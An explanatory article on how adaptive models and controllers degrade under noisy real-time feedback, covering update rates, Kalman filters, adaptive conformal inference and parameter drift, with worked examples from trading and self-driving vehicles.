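# Adaptive models with noisy real-time feedback: how they degrade, in finance and in self-driving vehicles

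## What an adaptive model is and how noise enters its feedback

An adaptive model is a model or controller whose settings change while it runs, in response to feedback from live measurements or results. A setting is any number the model can adjust, such as a weight in a neural network, the calibration of a sensor, or an estimate of how far a share price usually moves in a day. Trading firms adapt their models because markets change, and engineers of self-driving vehicles adapt theirs because loads, tyres, weather and sensors change. In both fields, part of the feedback is noise, which carries no information about the quantity the setting should match. Adapting can keep a model current when a fixed model would go out of date, but because the model responds to noise as well as information, it can also move away from settings that were right.

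People accept that risk because a fixed model degrades once conditions differ from those it was designed for. Aircraft designers met this problem early. By the 1950s, high-performance aircraft flew in such varied conditions that an autopilot with constant gains (a gain is how strongly a controller reacts to an error) worked in only a small part of that range (Annaswamy and Fradkov, *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, 2021). The X-15, an American rocket plane, made 65 flights with a "self-adaptive" controller between December 1961 and 1967, and the last ended in a fatal accident.

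The adaptive controller helped, but only in part of the flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) compares pilots' ratings of the X-15 that had the controller with their ratings of the other two X-15s, which had fixed gains. Where the air pressed only weakly on the control surfaces, and above all on re-entry from high altitude, the adaptive controller damped out the aircraft's swings much earlier. Elsewhere the fixed gains were good enough, and the ratings barely differed.

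### Fixed rules, changing settings and self-influence

A stop-loss order sells a shareholding once its price has fallen by, say, 5 percent. A basic cruise control opens the throttle in proportion to how far the car is below its set speed. Both are fixed rules that react to feedback. Their behaviour changes with the price or the speed, but the 5 percent and the proportion stay the same.

An adaptive model also uses feedback to adjust those numbers. A program might re-estimate the share's volatility (the typical size of its daily moves) every evening and widen or narrow the 5 percent to match. A cruise control might detect from sluggish acceleration that the car is towing a trailer, and react more strongly from then on.

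A model can also influence its own feedback. A fund that buys heavily in a thinly traded share pushes the price up, and if its program treats a rising price as a reason to buy, part of that signal comes from the fund's own purchases. A self-driving car that pulls assertively into junctions makes other drivers brake, so its logs record drivers who give way.

This kind of influence can occur whether or not any setting changes. A large enough stop-loss sale lowers the price and triggers other people's stop-losses, even though no threshold has changed. Influence can also be intended. A cruise control is supposed to affect the speed it measures, and its designer allowed for that. Influence causes problems when the model is updated as though its own effect were independent information about the world.

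Control engineers define "adaptive" more narrowly than everyday usage does. In *Adaptive Control*, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) count a system as truly adaptive only if it measures its own performance and corrects its settings from the result. An airliner's autopilot that looks up its gains in a table, by speed and altitude, does not qualify, because it never checks whether changing the gains helped. Noisy performance readings cannot make such a table drift, but the table fails if the relation between flight conditions and the right gains changes.

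### The basic update

Most adaptive models, however elaborate, contain some version of this rule:

new setting = old setting + adaptation rate × (signal − old setting)

The term in brackets is the error, and the adaptation rate is the fraction of each new error that goes into the setting. The model never changes at a rate of 0 and uses only the latest reading at a rate of 1.

Suppose a trading program tracks a share's spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices. The true spread stays at 10 cents. The program's setting starts at 10 cents, and the program then receives four noisy readings.

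| Reading (cents) | Setting at rate 0.5 | Setting at rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 13 | 10.6 |
| 7 | 10 | 10.24 |
| 13 | 11.5 | 10.52 |
| 4 | 7.75 | 9.86 |

The four readings average exactly 10, and a model that never updated would have been right throughout. The fast setting ends more than 2 cents off because it gives the latest reading so much weight, while the slow setting hardly moves. If the true spread instead jumps to 20 cents and the readings contain no noise, the fast setting does better. Starting from 10, it reaches 19.4 after four readings, while the slow one reaches only 13.4. The best rate therefore depends on how large the noise is compared with the real changes.

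For a model with many settings, Landau and colleagues give the rule one more factor:

new settings = old settings + adaptation gain × measurements × prediction error

Each setting is corrected in proportion to the measured value of its input at the time, so a setting whose input was zero does not change, while one with a large input receives a large share of the correction. This gives noise a second way to enter the update, through errors in the measured inputs.

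### How a feedback signal goes wrong

Random error is the mildest fault, because readings are too high and too low in equal measure and averaging many of them cancels the error. At a constant rate, though, the setting never settles, because each new reading moves it off the right value again. Landau and colleagues point out that the rate has to shrink towards zero for the setting to settle. A rate of 1 divided by the number of readings so far does this, and turns the basic update into an ordinary average. But the thousandth reading then counts for only a thousandth of that average, so the setting barely responds to a real change in the world.

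Averaging also has a condition attached, which is easy to overlook. With φ for the measurements that multiply the error and w for the noise in the next reading, the condition is

E{φ(t) w(t+1)} = 0

where E means the long-run average. In words, the noise must be unrelated to the measurements that went into the prediction. Consider a model that predicts the next reading from the last one. If a disturbance persists from one reading to the next, it appears in the input and again in the error, the product of the two no longer averages to zero, and the setting converges on a wrong number however long the model runs. Landau and colleagues show that recursive least squares, a standard updating method, is exposed to exactly this. It finds the right settings only when the noise is "white", each value independent of the ones before. A predictor that takes its own past predictions as inputs, in place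 of the noisy measurements, can escape the problem so long as the disturbance is unrelated to the signal driving the system.

Constant bias is an error that always points the same way. If the price feed overstates every spread by 3 cents, the setting converges on 13, and more averaging only makes 13 look more certain. Indirect measurements are prone to this kind of error. In a phosphate-drying furnace that Landau and colleagues describe, the controller infers the moisture of the product from its temperature. If the relation between the two shifted, every moisture estimate would be off in the same direction, and the temperature record would not show it. Correcting the bias requires an independent measurement, from either a second instrument or a periodic check against a known reference.

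Averaging copes poorly with occasional huge errors. At a rate of 0.1, one misprinted spread of 500 cents moves the setting from 10 to 59, and the setting then needs 37 clean readings to get back within a cent of the truth. The usual remedy is to cap or reject extreme errors before the update. With a cap of 20 cents, the misprint moves the setting by only 2. However, the cap also slows the response to real changes. If the spread really does jump to 60, the setting takes fifteen readings to reach 40.

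A delayed signal reflects past conditions. Averaging adds to the delay, because at a rate of 0.1 the readings that make up the setting are already nine updates old on average. On a steel-galvanizing line in Florange, France, jets of air strip excess zinc from a moving steel strip, but the gauge can measure the remaining coating only further along, once the strip has cooled. The strip runs at anything from 30 to 180 metres a minute, so the delay keeps changing. Landau and colleagues explain that the engineers tied the interval between samples to the speed of the strip, so that the delay always equals the same number of samples and the controller can allow for it. In general, the way to handle delay is to know how old a reading is and compare it with what the model was doing at that time.

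Missing data does harm mainly through the value the software substitutes for it. If every second reading fails to arrive and the program records a zero instead, the setting will be about 5 when the true spread is 10. Leaving the setting unchanged until the next real reading is better, but this assumes that the gaps are random, and often they aren't. Quotes tend to vanish when a market is in turmoil, and cameras lose lane markings in heavy rain, so the readings that do arrive come mostly from easy conditions. Their average may be a precise estimate for those conditions, but it is a biased estimate for conditions overall. In such cases, the modeller needs to know why the data is missing.

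The last fault is that the feedback depends on the model's own actions. Suppose other traders copy the program's quotes, so that each cent in its setting adds half a cent to the next spread it measures. That fraction, one half, is the loop gain. If the spread would be 10 cents without the program, the setting settles at 20 cents, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. Every later measurement is then also 20 cents, which makes the setting look correct. If the loop gain were one, the setting would climb without limit.

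Landau and colleagues describe this kind of dependence in a vibration-damping rig in Grenoble. One sensor picks up an incoming vibration, and an actuator further down the structure cancels it. The actuator's forces also travel back through the metal to the sensor, so the measurement of the disturbance includes the controller's output. Engineers had long treated such systems as having no feedback. Averaging over a longer period doesn't remove the error, because the unwanted part of the signal changes with the model. Engineers have to find out how much of the output returns to the sensor, then either subtract it or design the controller to account for it.

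### The control loop and the adaptation loop

A system that both acts and adapts has two loops, one inside the other. The inner control loop measures, acts and measures again with its settings held fixed, while the slower outer adaptation loop changes those settings. In the cruise control, the control loop corrects the speed many times a second, and the adaptation loop adjusts the strength of those corrections over minutes. Landau and colleagues add that practical systems often have a third level, which monitors whether conditions are suitable for adaptation.

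If a controller's settings are fixed, an engineer can prove once that the control loop is stable, meaning that disturbances die away. An adaptive controller changes its settings in response to measurements, so a proof for one set of settings gives little assurance that the loop will stay stable as they change.

The adaptation loop can move a setting to a value that makes the control loop unstable. The X-15's controller operated close to that value by design, raising its gain until the control loop just began to oscillate and then holding it there. According to NASA, electrical noise could register as oscillation and lower the gain even though nothing about the aircraft had changed. Large pilot commands could saturate the electronics and mask the real oscillation, so the gain rose past the critical value and the loop became unstable.

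The adaptation loop can also oscillate without any noise, even if the control loop would be stable at every setting it passes through. Suppose a car needs a constant steering correction of 10 units to run straight. The correction starts at 0 and the adaptation rate is 0.5, but the measured error reflects the correction in force three updates earlier. The correction goes 5, 10, 15, 20 and peaks at 22.5, because the error showing that it has reached 10 arrives three updates late. It then falls to −5 by the twelfth update and climbs to 27.8 by the nineteenth, with each swing wider than the last. Any one of those corrections, held fixed, would at worst make the car pull steadily to one side. At a rate of 0.1, the correction rises gradually to 10 and never overshoots.

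The first widely known adaptation rule, the MIT rule of 1958, had a similar problem. It adjusted a controller's settings in whatever direction reduced the current error, and Annaswamy and Fradkov write that it could become unstable when the adjustment lagged far enough behind the measurement. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews this and several other unexpected instabilities and concludes that practitioners had good reason to distrust the technology. One of his explanations is that an adaptive controller's model of the system it controls is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so an update that looks like an improvement according to the model may take the controller outside that range and cause instability.

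In a simulation by Landau and colleagues, the natural frequency of the controlled system dropped by 40 percent partway through the run. A conventional fixed controller, tuned for the original frequency, then performed badly. Adding adaptation restored performance after a transition period but left a persistent high-frequency ripple, because the model inside the adaptation loop was simpler than the real system. Filtering the data removed the ripple but slowed adaptation slightly. A fixed controller designed to tolerate such variation was a little slower under the original conditions, but its performance stayed acceptable after the change without adaptation. Adaptive models should be compared with this kind of fixed controller, because comparing them with a badly tuned one exaggerates the benefit of adapting.

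## Choosing how fast to adapt when the feedback is noisy

An engineer can calculate the best adaptation rate from how noisy each reading is and how far the true value moves between readings. Few engineers know either at the start, so they begin by measuring the noise.

### Measuring the noise

The most direct way to measure a sensor's noise is to take repeated readings while the true value stays constant. A parked car's speed is zero, so anything its speed sensor reports is error. The mean of the readings is the sensor's bias, and their variance (the average squared distance from that mean) is the noise variance, r. Fifty independent readings typically give r to within about 20 percent. The readings should be taken in conditions close to normal use, because a sensor may be much noisier on a rough road than in a car park.

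If the true value keeps changing, a second sensor can help estimate the noise. When two sensors measure the same thing at the same moment, subtracting one reading from the other cancels the true value, and the variance of the difference is the sum of their noise variances. If one sensor is an accurate reference instrument, almost all of the difference is the other's error, including any bias. Two sensors of the same make are less useful because any error they share, such as reading high in hot weather, also cancels out.

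Traders can rarely use either method, since a market neither stands still nor comes with a reference instrument. They have to work from the readings alone. Suppose the true value takes a random step of variance q between readings, and each reading adds independent noise of variance r. The change from one reading to the next then contains one step and two lots of noise, so its variance is q + 2r. Neighbouring changes also share a reading. If that reading is too high, the change before it comes out too large and the change after it too small, which makes the average product of neighbouring changes −r. Therefore

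r = −(average product of neighbouring changes)

q = (variance of the changes) − 2r

With r = 1 and q = 0.01, the variance is 2.01 and the average product is −1. The formula for r works well, but q is the small difference between two much larger numbers, so its estimate from 1,000 readings has a typical error of about 0.09, nine times q.

A better method is to replay the same record through the basic update at many candidate rates and keep the rate that best predicts each next reading. For these values of q and r, the best rate is 0.095, and 1,000 readings are enough to estimate it to within about 0.013. It is harder to determine how long a trading record must be. Because the replay uses recorded data (an open-loop test), it is valid only if the model's output does not affect the readings.

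### The best rate for a moving target

The calculation of the best rate starts from the setting's error, e, which is the true value minus the setting. Between updates the true value moves by a step w, so the gap becomes e + w. An update at rate η closes a fraction η of that gap but also adds η times the reading's noise, v:

new e = (1 − η)(e + w) − ηv

The old error, the step and the noise are independent, so their variances add. Once the process has settled, the error has the same variance, P, before and after each update:

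P = (1 − η)²(P + q) + η²r

Solving for P gives

P = [(1 − η)²q + η²r] / [η(2 − η)]

The term with q is the cost of lagging behind the true value, and it shrinks as the rate rises. The term with r is the cost of following noise, and it grows. P is smallest where η² + λη − λ = 0, with λ = q/r, so the best rate is

η = (−λ + √(λ² + 4λ)) / 2

For small λ this is roughly the square root of λ. With r = 1 and q = 0.01, the costs are:

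| Rate | Error from lag | Error from noise | Total, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.493 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.095 (best) | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.333 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table gives no steady error for a setting that never changes, because its error keeps growing. If the setting starts exactly right, its error variance grows by 0.01 with every reading. After 34 readings, it is higher than that of an adaptive model with the badly chosen rate of 0.5.

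The rate doesn't have to be exactly right. If the engineer's estimate of λ is four times too high or too low, P rises by only about 26 percent, so a rough measurement of the noise is enough. A large change in the noise has a bigger effect. If the typical size of the noise triples, r rises to 9, and P climbs to 0.49 if the rate stays at 0.095. At the new best rate of 0.033, P would be 0.295, which is still three times its value before the change. Failing to retune makes P about two-thirds higher than that.

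### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, arrives at the same rate by keeping a running estimate of its own error variance. It recalculates the adaptation rate, known as the Kalman gain or K, at every reading. Li and Deng (2026), in *Outlier-robust Autocovariance Least Square Estimation via Iteratively Reweighted Least Square*, give the general equations for many settings at once. For a single setting that follows a random walk, they reduce to three lines:

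predicted variance = P + q

K = predicted variance / (predicted variance + r)

new P = (1 − K) × predicted variance

If the filter starts with no knowledge of the true value, and again r = 1 and q = 0.01, its first four gains are 1, 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26. With q = 0, they would be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, as in an ordinary average. With q = 0.01, the gains keep falling until they level off at 0.095, where a lower gain would add more error from lag than it removed from noise.

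*Physics constrained learning of stochastic characteristics* (2025) notes that the Kalman filter is the optimal estimator for a linear system with bell-curve noise. For other kinds of noise with known variances, it is still the best linear estimator. Both results depend on having the right q and r. The filter calculates its gain without using the readings, so a burst of noise cannot raise the gain, but the filter also does not slow down when a sensor deteriorates. An adaptive Kalman filter re-estimates q and r from the readings as it runs, so it can slow down in that case, but a burst of noise can also raise its gain.

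The ratio in the gain, signal divided by signal plus noise, also appears in the training of language models. In *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) derived a learning rate of this form, where the signal is the average direction of improvement and the noise is the scatter around it. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems for up to 285 steps. When their method used this rate instead of a fixed one, accuracy rose from 85.90 to 87.19 percent on the school-level GSM8K test but fell from 25.74 to 24.55 percent on the harder OlympiadBench. The model was trained before deployment and its answers were scored by rules, so the results are only indirect evidence about live feedback.

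### Estimating the noise while the model runs

The correlation between successive prediction errors shows whether a rate is right. A prediction error is the reading minus the setting just before the update, and at the best rate successive errors are uncorrelated. With r = 1 and q = 0.01, a rate of 0.01 gives a correlation of +0.33, because the setting lags behind the true value and stays on the same side of it for long stretches. A rate of 0.5 gives −0.24, because each update follows the noise too far and the next error tends to have the opposite sign.

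*Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) describes a method by the engineer Raman Mehra that builds on this. It starts from guesses for q and r, checks whether the prediction errors are uncorrelated, and adjusts the guesses if they are not. According to the same work, the gain can be correct even when q and r are far from their true values. With a single setting, this is because only the ratio of q to r affects the gain. But the filter's estimate of its own error variance equals K × r. If q and r are both ten times too small, the filter tracks just as well, but its estimate is a tenth of the real error variance, which matters to anyone who relies on that figure to judge safety.

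The size of the prediction errors and the correlation between successive errors can together show what has changed. Suppose a filter with its rate fixed at 0.095 has prediction errors with a variance of 1.1, and the variance jumps to 9.5. The noise variance r may have risen from 1 to 9, or the true value may have started moving faster, with q at 1.53. The errors are equally large either way, but their correlation settles at −0.04 if the noise rose and +0.80 if the true value sped up. However, estimating the correlation takes time, since twenty readings give it only to within about 0.2, and a short burst of noise may be over by then.

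Programs that use only the size of the errors can therefore choose a badly wrong rate. *Using Artificial Market Models to Forecast Financial Time-Series* averages squared prediction errors over a window of fixed length, and estimates both q and r from past errors. Suppose a simpler program keeps r at its calibrated value of 1 and attributes any extra error to q. When the noise rises to r = 9, this program raises its rate from 0.095 to 0.69, and P rises to 4.7, sixteen times what the correct rate would give. The higher rate also makes the prediction errors larger, so the next estimate of q is higher again and the rate rises to 0.92, which makes the setting little more than a copy of the latest reading.

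Outliers distort the estimates in the opposite direction. In a simulation by Li and Deng, 15 percent of readings carried extra noise about eight times the normal size. This raised the expected variance of the prediction errors from 4.3 to 32.4 but hardly affected the correlations between them. A program that relies on the higher variance will treat all its readings as noisy and adapt more slowly, although 85 percent of them are unaffected. Li and Deng therefore discard any prediction error larger than 3.5 times the typical size before estimating anything. They calculate the typical size from a median, which the outliers barely affect. However, like a cap on extreme errors, this rule also delays the response to a real jump.

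Noise that persists from one reading to the next is even harder to handle. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) proves that prediction errors are uncorrelated if and only if the steps of the true value are uncorrelated. Its filter uses any remaining correlation to learn how each step depends on earlier ones. The proof requires the noise in each reading to be independent. If a sensor reads 3 units too high for twenty readings and then recovers, its record looks the same as if the true value had risen by 3 and fallen back. Telling the two cases apart requires a second source of evidence, which is one reason self-driving cars combine several sensors.

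### Running several rates side by side

An engineer can avoid estimating q and r by running several copies of the model at different adaptation rates and giving the most weight to whichever has predicted best recently. The interacting multiple model filter applies a version of this to Kalman filters, switching between models according to how probable each one looks.

In *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a simulated seller of two products, who set both prices in each period and saw only the resulting revenue, with noise added. Six copies of the pricing program discarded what they had learned and restarted at different intervals, from every 32 periods to every 1,024, and another program used a weighted combination of their suggestions. Frequent restarts have much the same effect as a high adaptation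 rate. Over 30 runs of 1,000 periods, a program that never restarted lost the least revenue when demand was fixed. When demand drifted, the restarting programs did better, and their advantage grew with the drift. The weighted combination meant the seller did not have to choose a schedule in advance, but under fixed demand it still lost more revenue than the program that never restarted.

The effect of a burst of noise on such a scheme depends on whether the noise is independent from one reading to the next or persists. If r rises to 9 and the noise is independent, prediction errors have a variance of 9.3 at a rate of 0.033 and 12.0 at a rate of 0.5. The slow copy predicts better, so the weight correctly shifts toward it, although over ten readings chance can easily reverse the ranking. If the noise persists, the fast copy predicts the next reading better because it has adapted to the sensor's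 temporary error, so the scheme gives more weight to the copy whose setting is furthest from the truth.

### Detecting changes

A change detector lets the model adapt slowly while the readings look steady, and speeds up adaptation or restarts the model when they don't. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) describes such a method, in which the step size shrinks over time but increases again when the data appear to shift.

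The cumulative-sum test, a standard detector, adds up how far each reading lies above the setting, subtracting a small allowance each time. It resets any negative total to zero and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. If the noise has a typical size of 1, the allowance is 0.5 and the limit is 5, a standard approximation gives about 930 readings between false alarms and about 10 readings to detect a real rise of 1. If the typical noise then triples and the limit stays the same, false alarms come about every 11 readings. An operator could not tell from the alarm alone whether the readings had become noisier or had really risen.

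A false alarm makes the estimate much worse if the model responds by starting afresh, because the model discards an estimate with an error variance of perhaps 0.3 and relies on a single reading whose noise variance is now 9. Dividing each reading by the recent typical size of the noise brings the false alarms back down. But a real jump also raises this measure of the noise, so the detector responds more slowly to real changes.

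### Adaptive conformal inference

Many systems need a range as well as a single forecast. A risk manager, for example, might want an interval that contains tomorrow's volatility nine days out of ten. Conformal methods build such an interval from the model's past errors, which works as long as the future resembles the past. If 90 percent of recent errors were smaller than 4 units, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 4 units.

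Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, added an adaptation loop. Their method, known as ACI, replaces the fixed 90th percentile with a moving one. Let α be the target miss rate, here 0.1, and let αₜ be the miss rate the program currently aims for, so that an αₜ of 0.05 means using the 95th percentile. After each outcome,

new αₜ = old αₜ + γ × (α − miss)

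where a miss counts as 1, a hit counts as 0, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the changes balance when the intervals miss 10 percent of the time.

Gibbs and Candès proved that the average miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of data, but the guarantee is weak over short periods. If αₜ starts at 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the average miss rate after T forecasts is within 181/T of the target. That allows a gap of 18 percentage points after 1,000 trading days, and guaranteeing a gap of at most one point takes about 70 years of daily data. The actual gap is usually much smaller.

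Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using a standard forecasting model that they refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days. In two-year windows, the adaptive interval contained the outcome on about 90 percent of days, with no more variation than chance would produce. Without adaptation, the share strayed far from 90 percent for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. The four stocks they plot in the main paper are ones on which the fixed method clearly failed, so those plots exaggerate the typical benefit. They chose γ = 0.005 because it gave fairly stable behaviour in their experiments while still responding to shifts.

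A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), calls the choice of γ the critical difficulty in using ACI. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also describes results as highly sensitive to γ, with slow adaptation when it is too small and oscillation when it is too large. A single yes-or-no result per forecast is a very noisy signal, since even a perfect 90 percent interval misses one day in ten at random. At γ = 0.1, two misses in a row take αₜ from 0.1 to −0.08. A miss rate below zero requires an infinitely wide interval, which lasts about eight days. At γ = 0.005, it would take 23 misses in a row to push αₜ below zero.

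*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) shows this happening with real data, in a test of ACI on Amazon's share price from 2006 to 2014. Raising γ from 0.005 to 0.1 brought coverage (the share of outcomes inside the interval) very close to 90 percent, but largely because ACI kept producing infinite intervals. Coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of success, and an evaluation should also include interval width.

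### The feedback-control version

Angelopoulos and his co-authors rebuilt the method as a PID controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the expected next error. The part that responds to the current error directly widens the margin after a miss and narrows it after a hit, which avoids the infinite intervals. Its step size is usually a tenth of the largest forecast error in a recent window, so one unusually large error can raise the step size for as long as it remains in the window. If the largest error is normally 5 cents, each miss widens the margin by 0.45 cents. After a misprint that produces an error of 50 cents, each miss widens it by 4.5 cents.

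The second part corrects for the running total of misses above or below the target. It steadied coverage on Google's share price for most of the period, but coverage began to oscillate towards the end. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this partly to the total counting every result since the start, so that a surplus of hits years ago can offset a run of misses today.

The third part forecasts the next error, which helps if the errors are predictable. During California's COVID-19 wave in winter 2020–21, US health officials used a forecast whose 80 percent intervals contained the number of deaths in only 2 of 10 weeks. The PID version's intervals contained it in 7 of 10, because that version learned from the same forecast's errors in other states. When the errors are unpredictable, the third part only adds noise, and it made some of the Amazon intervals noticeably less stable.

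Using a PID controller means choosing several rates instead of one. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) ran 343 differently tuned controllers side by side and weighted them by how narrow their intervals were and how often those intervals missed. The simulations used series of 6,000 readings whose mean stayed fixed, drifted or jumped, with 100 trials of each. The table gives the average interval width for one controller with preset tuning, for the weighted 343, and for AgACI, a weighted mix of ACI programs with different step sizes. Coverage was between 89.7 and 90.3 percent throughout.

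| Data | One controller | Weighted 343 | AgACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3.41 | 3.34 | 3.30 |
| Drifting | 5.08 | 4.98 | 5.69 |
| Jumping | 4.26 | 4.17 | 4.44 |

On the fixed series, where nothing changes, adapting made the intervals wider than necessary. The ideal interval there has a constant width of 3.29, and the single controller's intervals were about 4 percent wider than that, while the weighted controllers' were 1.5 percent wider. On the jumping series, the weighted controllers' intervals were narrower, but their coverage dropped further. In the worst stretch of 500 readings, their coverage averaged 87.3 percent, compared with 88.8 for the single controller and 84.8 for AgACI.

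### When the hit-or-miss signal is wrong

All these results assume that the program learns correctly whether each interval missed. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, studied what happens when some of the reports are flipped at random. Flipping creates more false misses than false hits, because there are many more hits to flip. Out of 100 forecasts with 90 hits and 10 misses, flipping 5 percent creates, on average, 4.5 false misses and 0.5 false hits. The program widens its intervals until the reported miss rate is 10 percent, when the true rate is 5.6 percent. If more than 10 percent of reports are flipped, the reported rate stays above 10 percent even when every interval is a hit, so the program keeps widening its intervals without end.

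The effect can be large. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (Xi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied ACI to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where the method outputs a set of possible labels instead of an interval. With 15 percent of the correct labels replaced by random ones, coverage was 8.4 percentage points away from its 90 percent target, and the average set contained 171 labels. A corrected update reduced the gap to 0.2 points and the average set to 13 labels, but it requires knowing the share of wrong labels.

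Wang and colleagues measure that share during operation. Their program occasionally outputs either every possible label, which must include the correct one, or no labels, which can't. Any feedback that contradicts the known result must be false, and counting these false reports gives the flip rate. Like the parked-car test, this method compares feedback with a known true value. The predictions in those rounds are useless, so an operator has to schedule them for times when nothing depends on the answer.

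## How noise makes an adaptive controller unstable, and the limits that prevent it

A badly chosen adaptation rate makes a model less accurate, but noise can do more damage in a controller. It can cause parameter drift, in which a setting moves slowly and steadily in one direction until the control loop becomes unstable. A low adaptation rate only delays the instability, and the controller may perform well until shortly before it fails.

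### A setting that can only rise

Suppose a device moves away from its target faster the further away it already is, as a broom balanced on a hand does. If x is its distance from the target and u is the controller's correction, then

x' = x + u

where x' is the change in x per second. The controller measures the distance as y and pushes back in proportion:

u = −k·y

With an exact measurement, x' = (1 − k)x, so the device returns to its target if k is above 1 and runs away if k is below 1. A designer who doesn't know how strong the push must be can let k grow for as long as any error remains:

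k' = y²

The controller works when measurements are exact. The quantity x² + (k − 1)² stays constant as the controller adapts, because the changes in its two terms cancel. If x starts at 0.8 and k at 0.4, that constant is 1. The distance x grows to 1 by the time k reaches 1, then shrinks to zero as k approaches 2, and k stays there because no error is left.

Now let y = x + noise, where the noise has a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.1 and changes too fast to move the device much. Once x has reached zero, y still fluctuates, and squaring removes its sign, so a reading of −0.1 raises k as much as a reading of +0.1. The average of y² is 0.01, so k rises by about 0.01 per second. Averaging over a longer period doesn't help, because the update squares the noise.

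In the equations so far, a large k does no harm. Real actuators take time to respond, however. Suppose the correction passes through two stages, each with a lag of 0.1 seconds. The loop is then stable if every root s of this equation has a negative real part:

(s − 1)(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0

Multiplied out, it becomes

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1) = 0

The standard test for a cubic requires k − 1 to be positive and 0.19 × 0.8 to exceed 0.01 × (k − 1), so k must lie between 1 and 16.2. At the upper limit, the corrections act half a cycle late and the device swings back and forth about 1.4 times a second.

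Starting from 2, k takes about 24 minutes to reach 16.2. After that the swings grow, which increases y² and makes k rise faster, so the loop cannot recover by itself. For most of that time, an operator watching only x would see little wrong, but a plot of k would show a steady climb from the start. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so halving the noise extends it to about 95 minutes and doubling the noise cuts it to about 6.

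### Repairs and their costs

A dead zone makes the adaptation loop ignore small readings, for example any y between −0.3 and 0.3. If the noise never exceeds 0.3, the drift stops. Bell-curve noise exceeds 0.3, three times its typical size, about once in 370 readings, so k still rises, but 34 times more slowly, and the loop fails after about 13 hours. Widening the dead zone to ±0.5 would postpone failure for nearly three years. However, the adaptation loop also ignores real errors that fall within the dead zone. If a constant force of 0.25 pushes on the device while k is 2, x settles at 0.25. Without noise, it stays there, whereas the original rule would have raised k and reduced the error.

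Leakage subtracts a small fraction of the setting all the time:

k' = y² − 0.002k

With noise of 0.1, k settles where the two terms balance, at 0.01 / 0.002 = 5, well inside the stable range. But the balance point rises with the noise. If the noise doubles, k rises toward 20 and passes the stability limit of 16.2 after 13 minutes.

Projection puts a hard cap on k, for example at 10. Whatever the noise, k drifts up to the cap and stays there. The controller then behaves like a fixed one at the strongest setting its designer allowed. The cap is hard to choose because the safe value depends on the actuator lags, which the designer may not know exactly. If wear doubled both lags to 0.2 seconds, the stability limit would fall to 6.4, and a cap of 10 would no longer keep the loop stable.

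The designer can also stop adaptation once the error has stayed small for long enough. If k freezes at 2, noise cannot move it, but the controller also cannot respond when the device changes. If the device became three times as unstable (x' = 3x + u), k would have to exceed 3 to stabilize it, so a frozen controller needs a rule for when to start adapting again.

The table gives approximate outcomes for bell-curve noise of three sizes, with k starting at 2.

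| Repair | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails after 95 minutes | Fails after 24 minutes | Fails after 6 minutes |
| Dead zone of 0.3 | Fails after over 2,000 years | Fails after 13 hours | Fails after 11 minutes |
| Leakage of 0.002k | k settles near 1.25 | k settles near 5 | Fails after 13 minutes |
| Cap at 10 | k stops at 10 | k stops at 10 | k stops at 10 |

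Dead zones and leakage depend on an estimate of the noise, and they can lose most of their benefit if that estimate is off by a factor of two. A cap depends instead on knowing how the device and its actuators behave.

Another common modification, normalization, divides each update by a measure of how large the signals are. In this example, the update could be y² / (1 + y²), so a single extreme reading could not raise k by more than 1 per second. Normalization would hardly slow the drift, since k would still rise by about 0.0097 per second.

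### Bursting and persistent excitation

Leakage causes a different problem when the noise disappears. With nothing to balance it, the leak pulls k down from 5, and after about 13 minutes k falls below 1. The device is now unstable, but x is so close to zero that its growth is too small to notice at first, and k keeps falling. If x is 0.001 when k passes 1, k drops to about 0.9 before the error is large enough to push it up again. About a minute after the crossing, x peaks between 0.13 and 0.14, over a hundred times its earlier size. Then k climbs back above 1, the error dies away, and the leak starts to pull k down again. Engineers call these sudden episodes bursting.

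The smaller the error x is when k falls below 1, the larger the burst that follows. If x is only a millionth at that point, it takes longer to become noticeable, k falls further in the meantime, and x peaks at just over 0.2. Later bursts gradually shrink, and the loop settles with k at 1 and x at about 0.045, where x² exactly balances the leak. Without leakage or noise, x would have gone to zero.

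Bursting happens because a quiet loop provides no information about its settings. When x is exactly zero, the measurement is zero whether k is 5, 1.5 or 0.5. The value of k affects the data only when something moves the device and the controller has to bring it back. Sensor noise keeps y changing, but those changes provide almost no information about whether k is right.

Persistent excitation rules this out. It requires the inputs to vary enough, in every time window of some fixed length, for the data to determine all the settings. For one setting, the average square of the signal that multiplies it must stay above some positive number in every window. With several settings, the signals must also vary independently. If two signals are always equal, the data determine only the sum of their settings, so one setting can drift up while the other drifts down.

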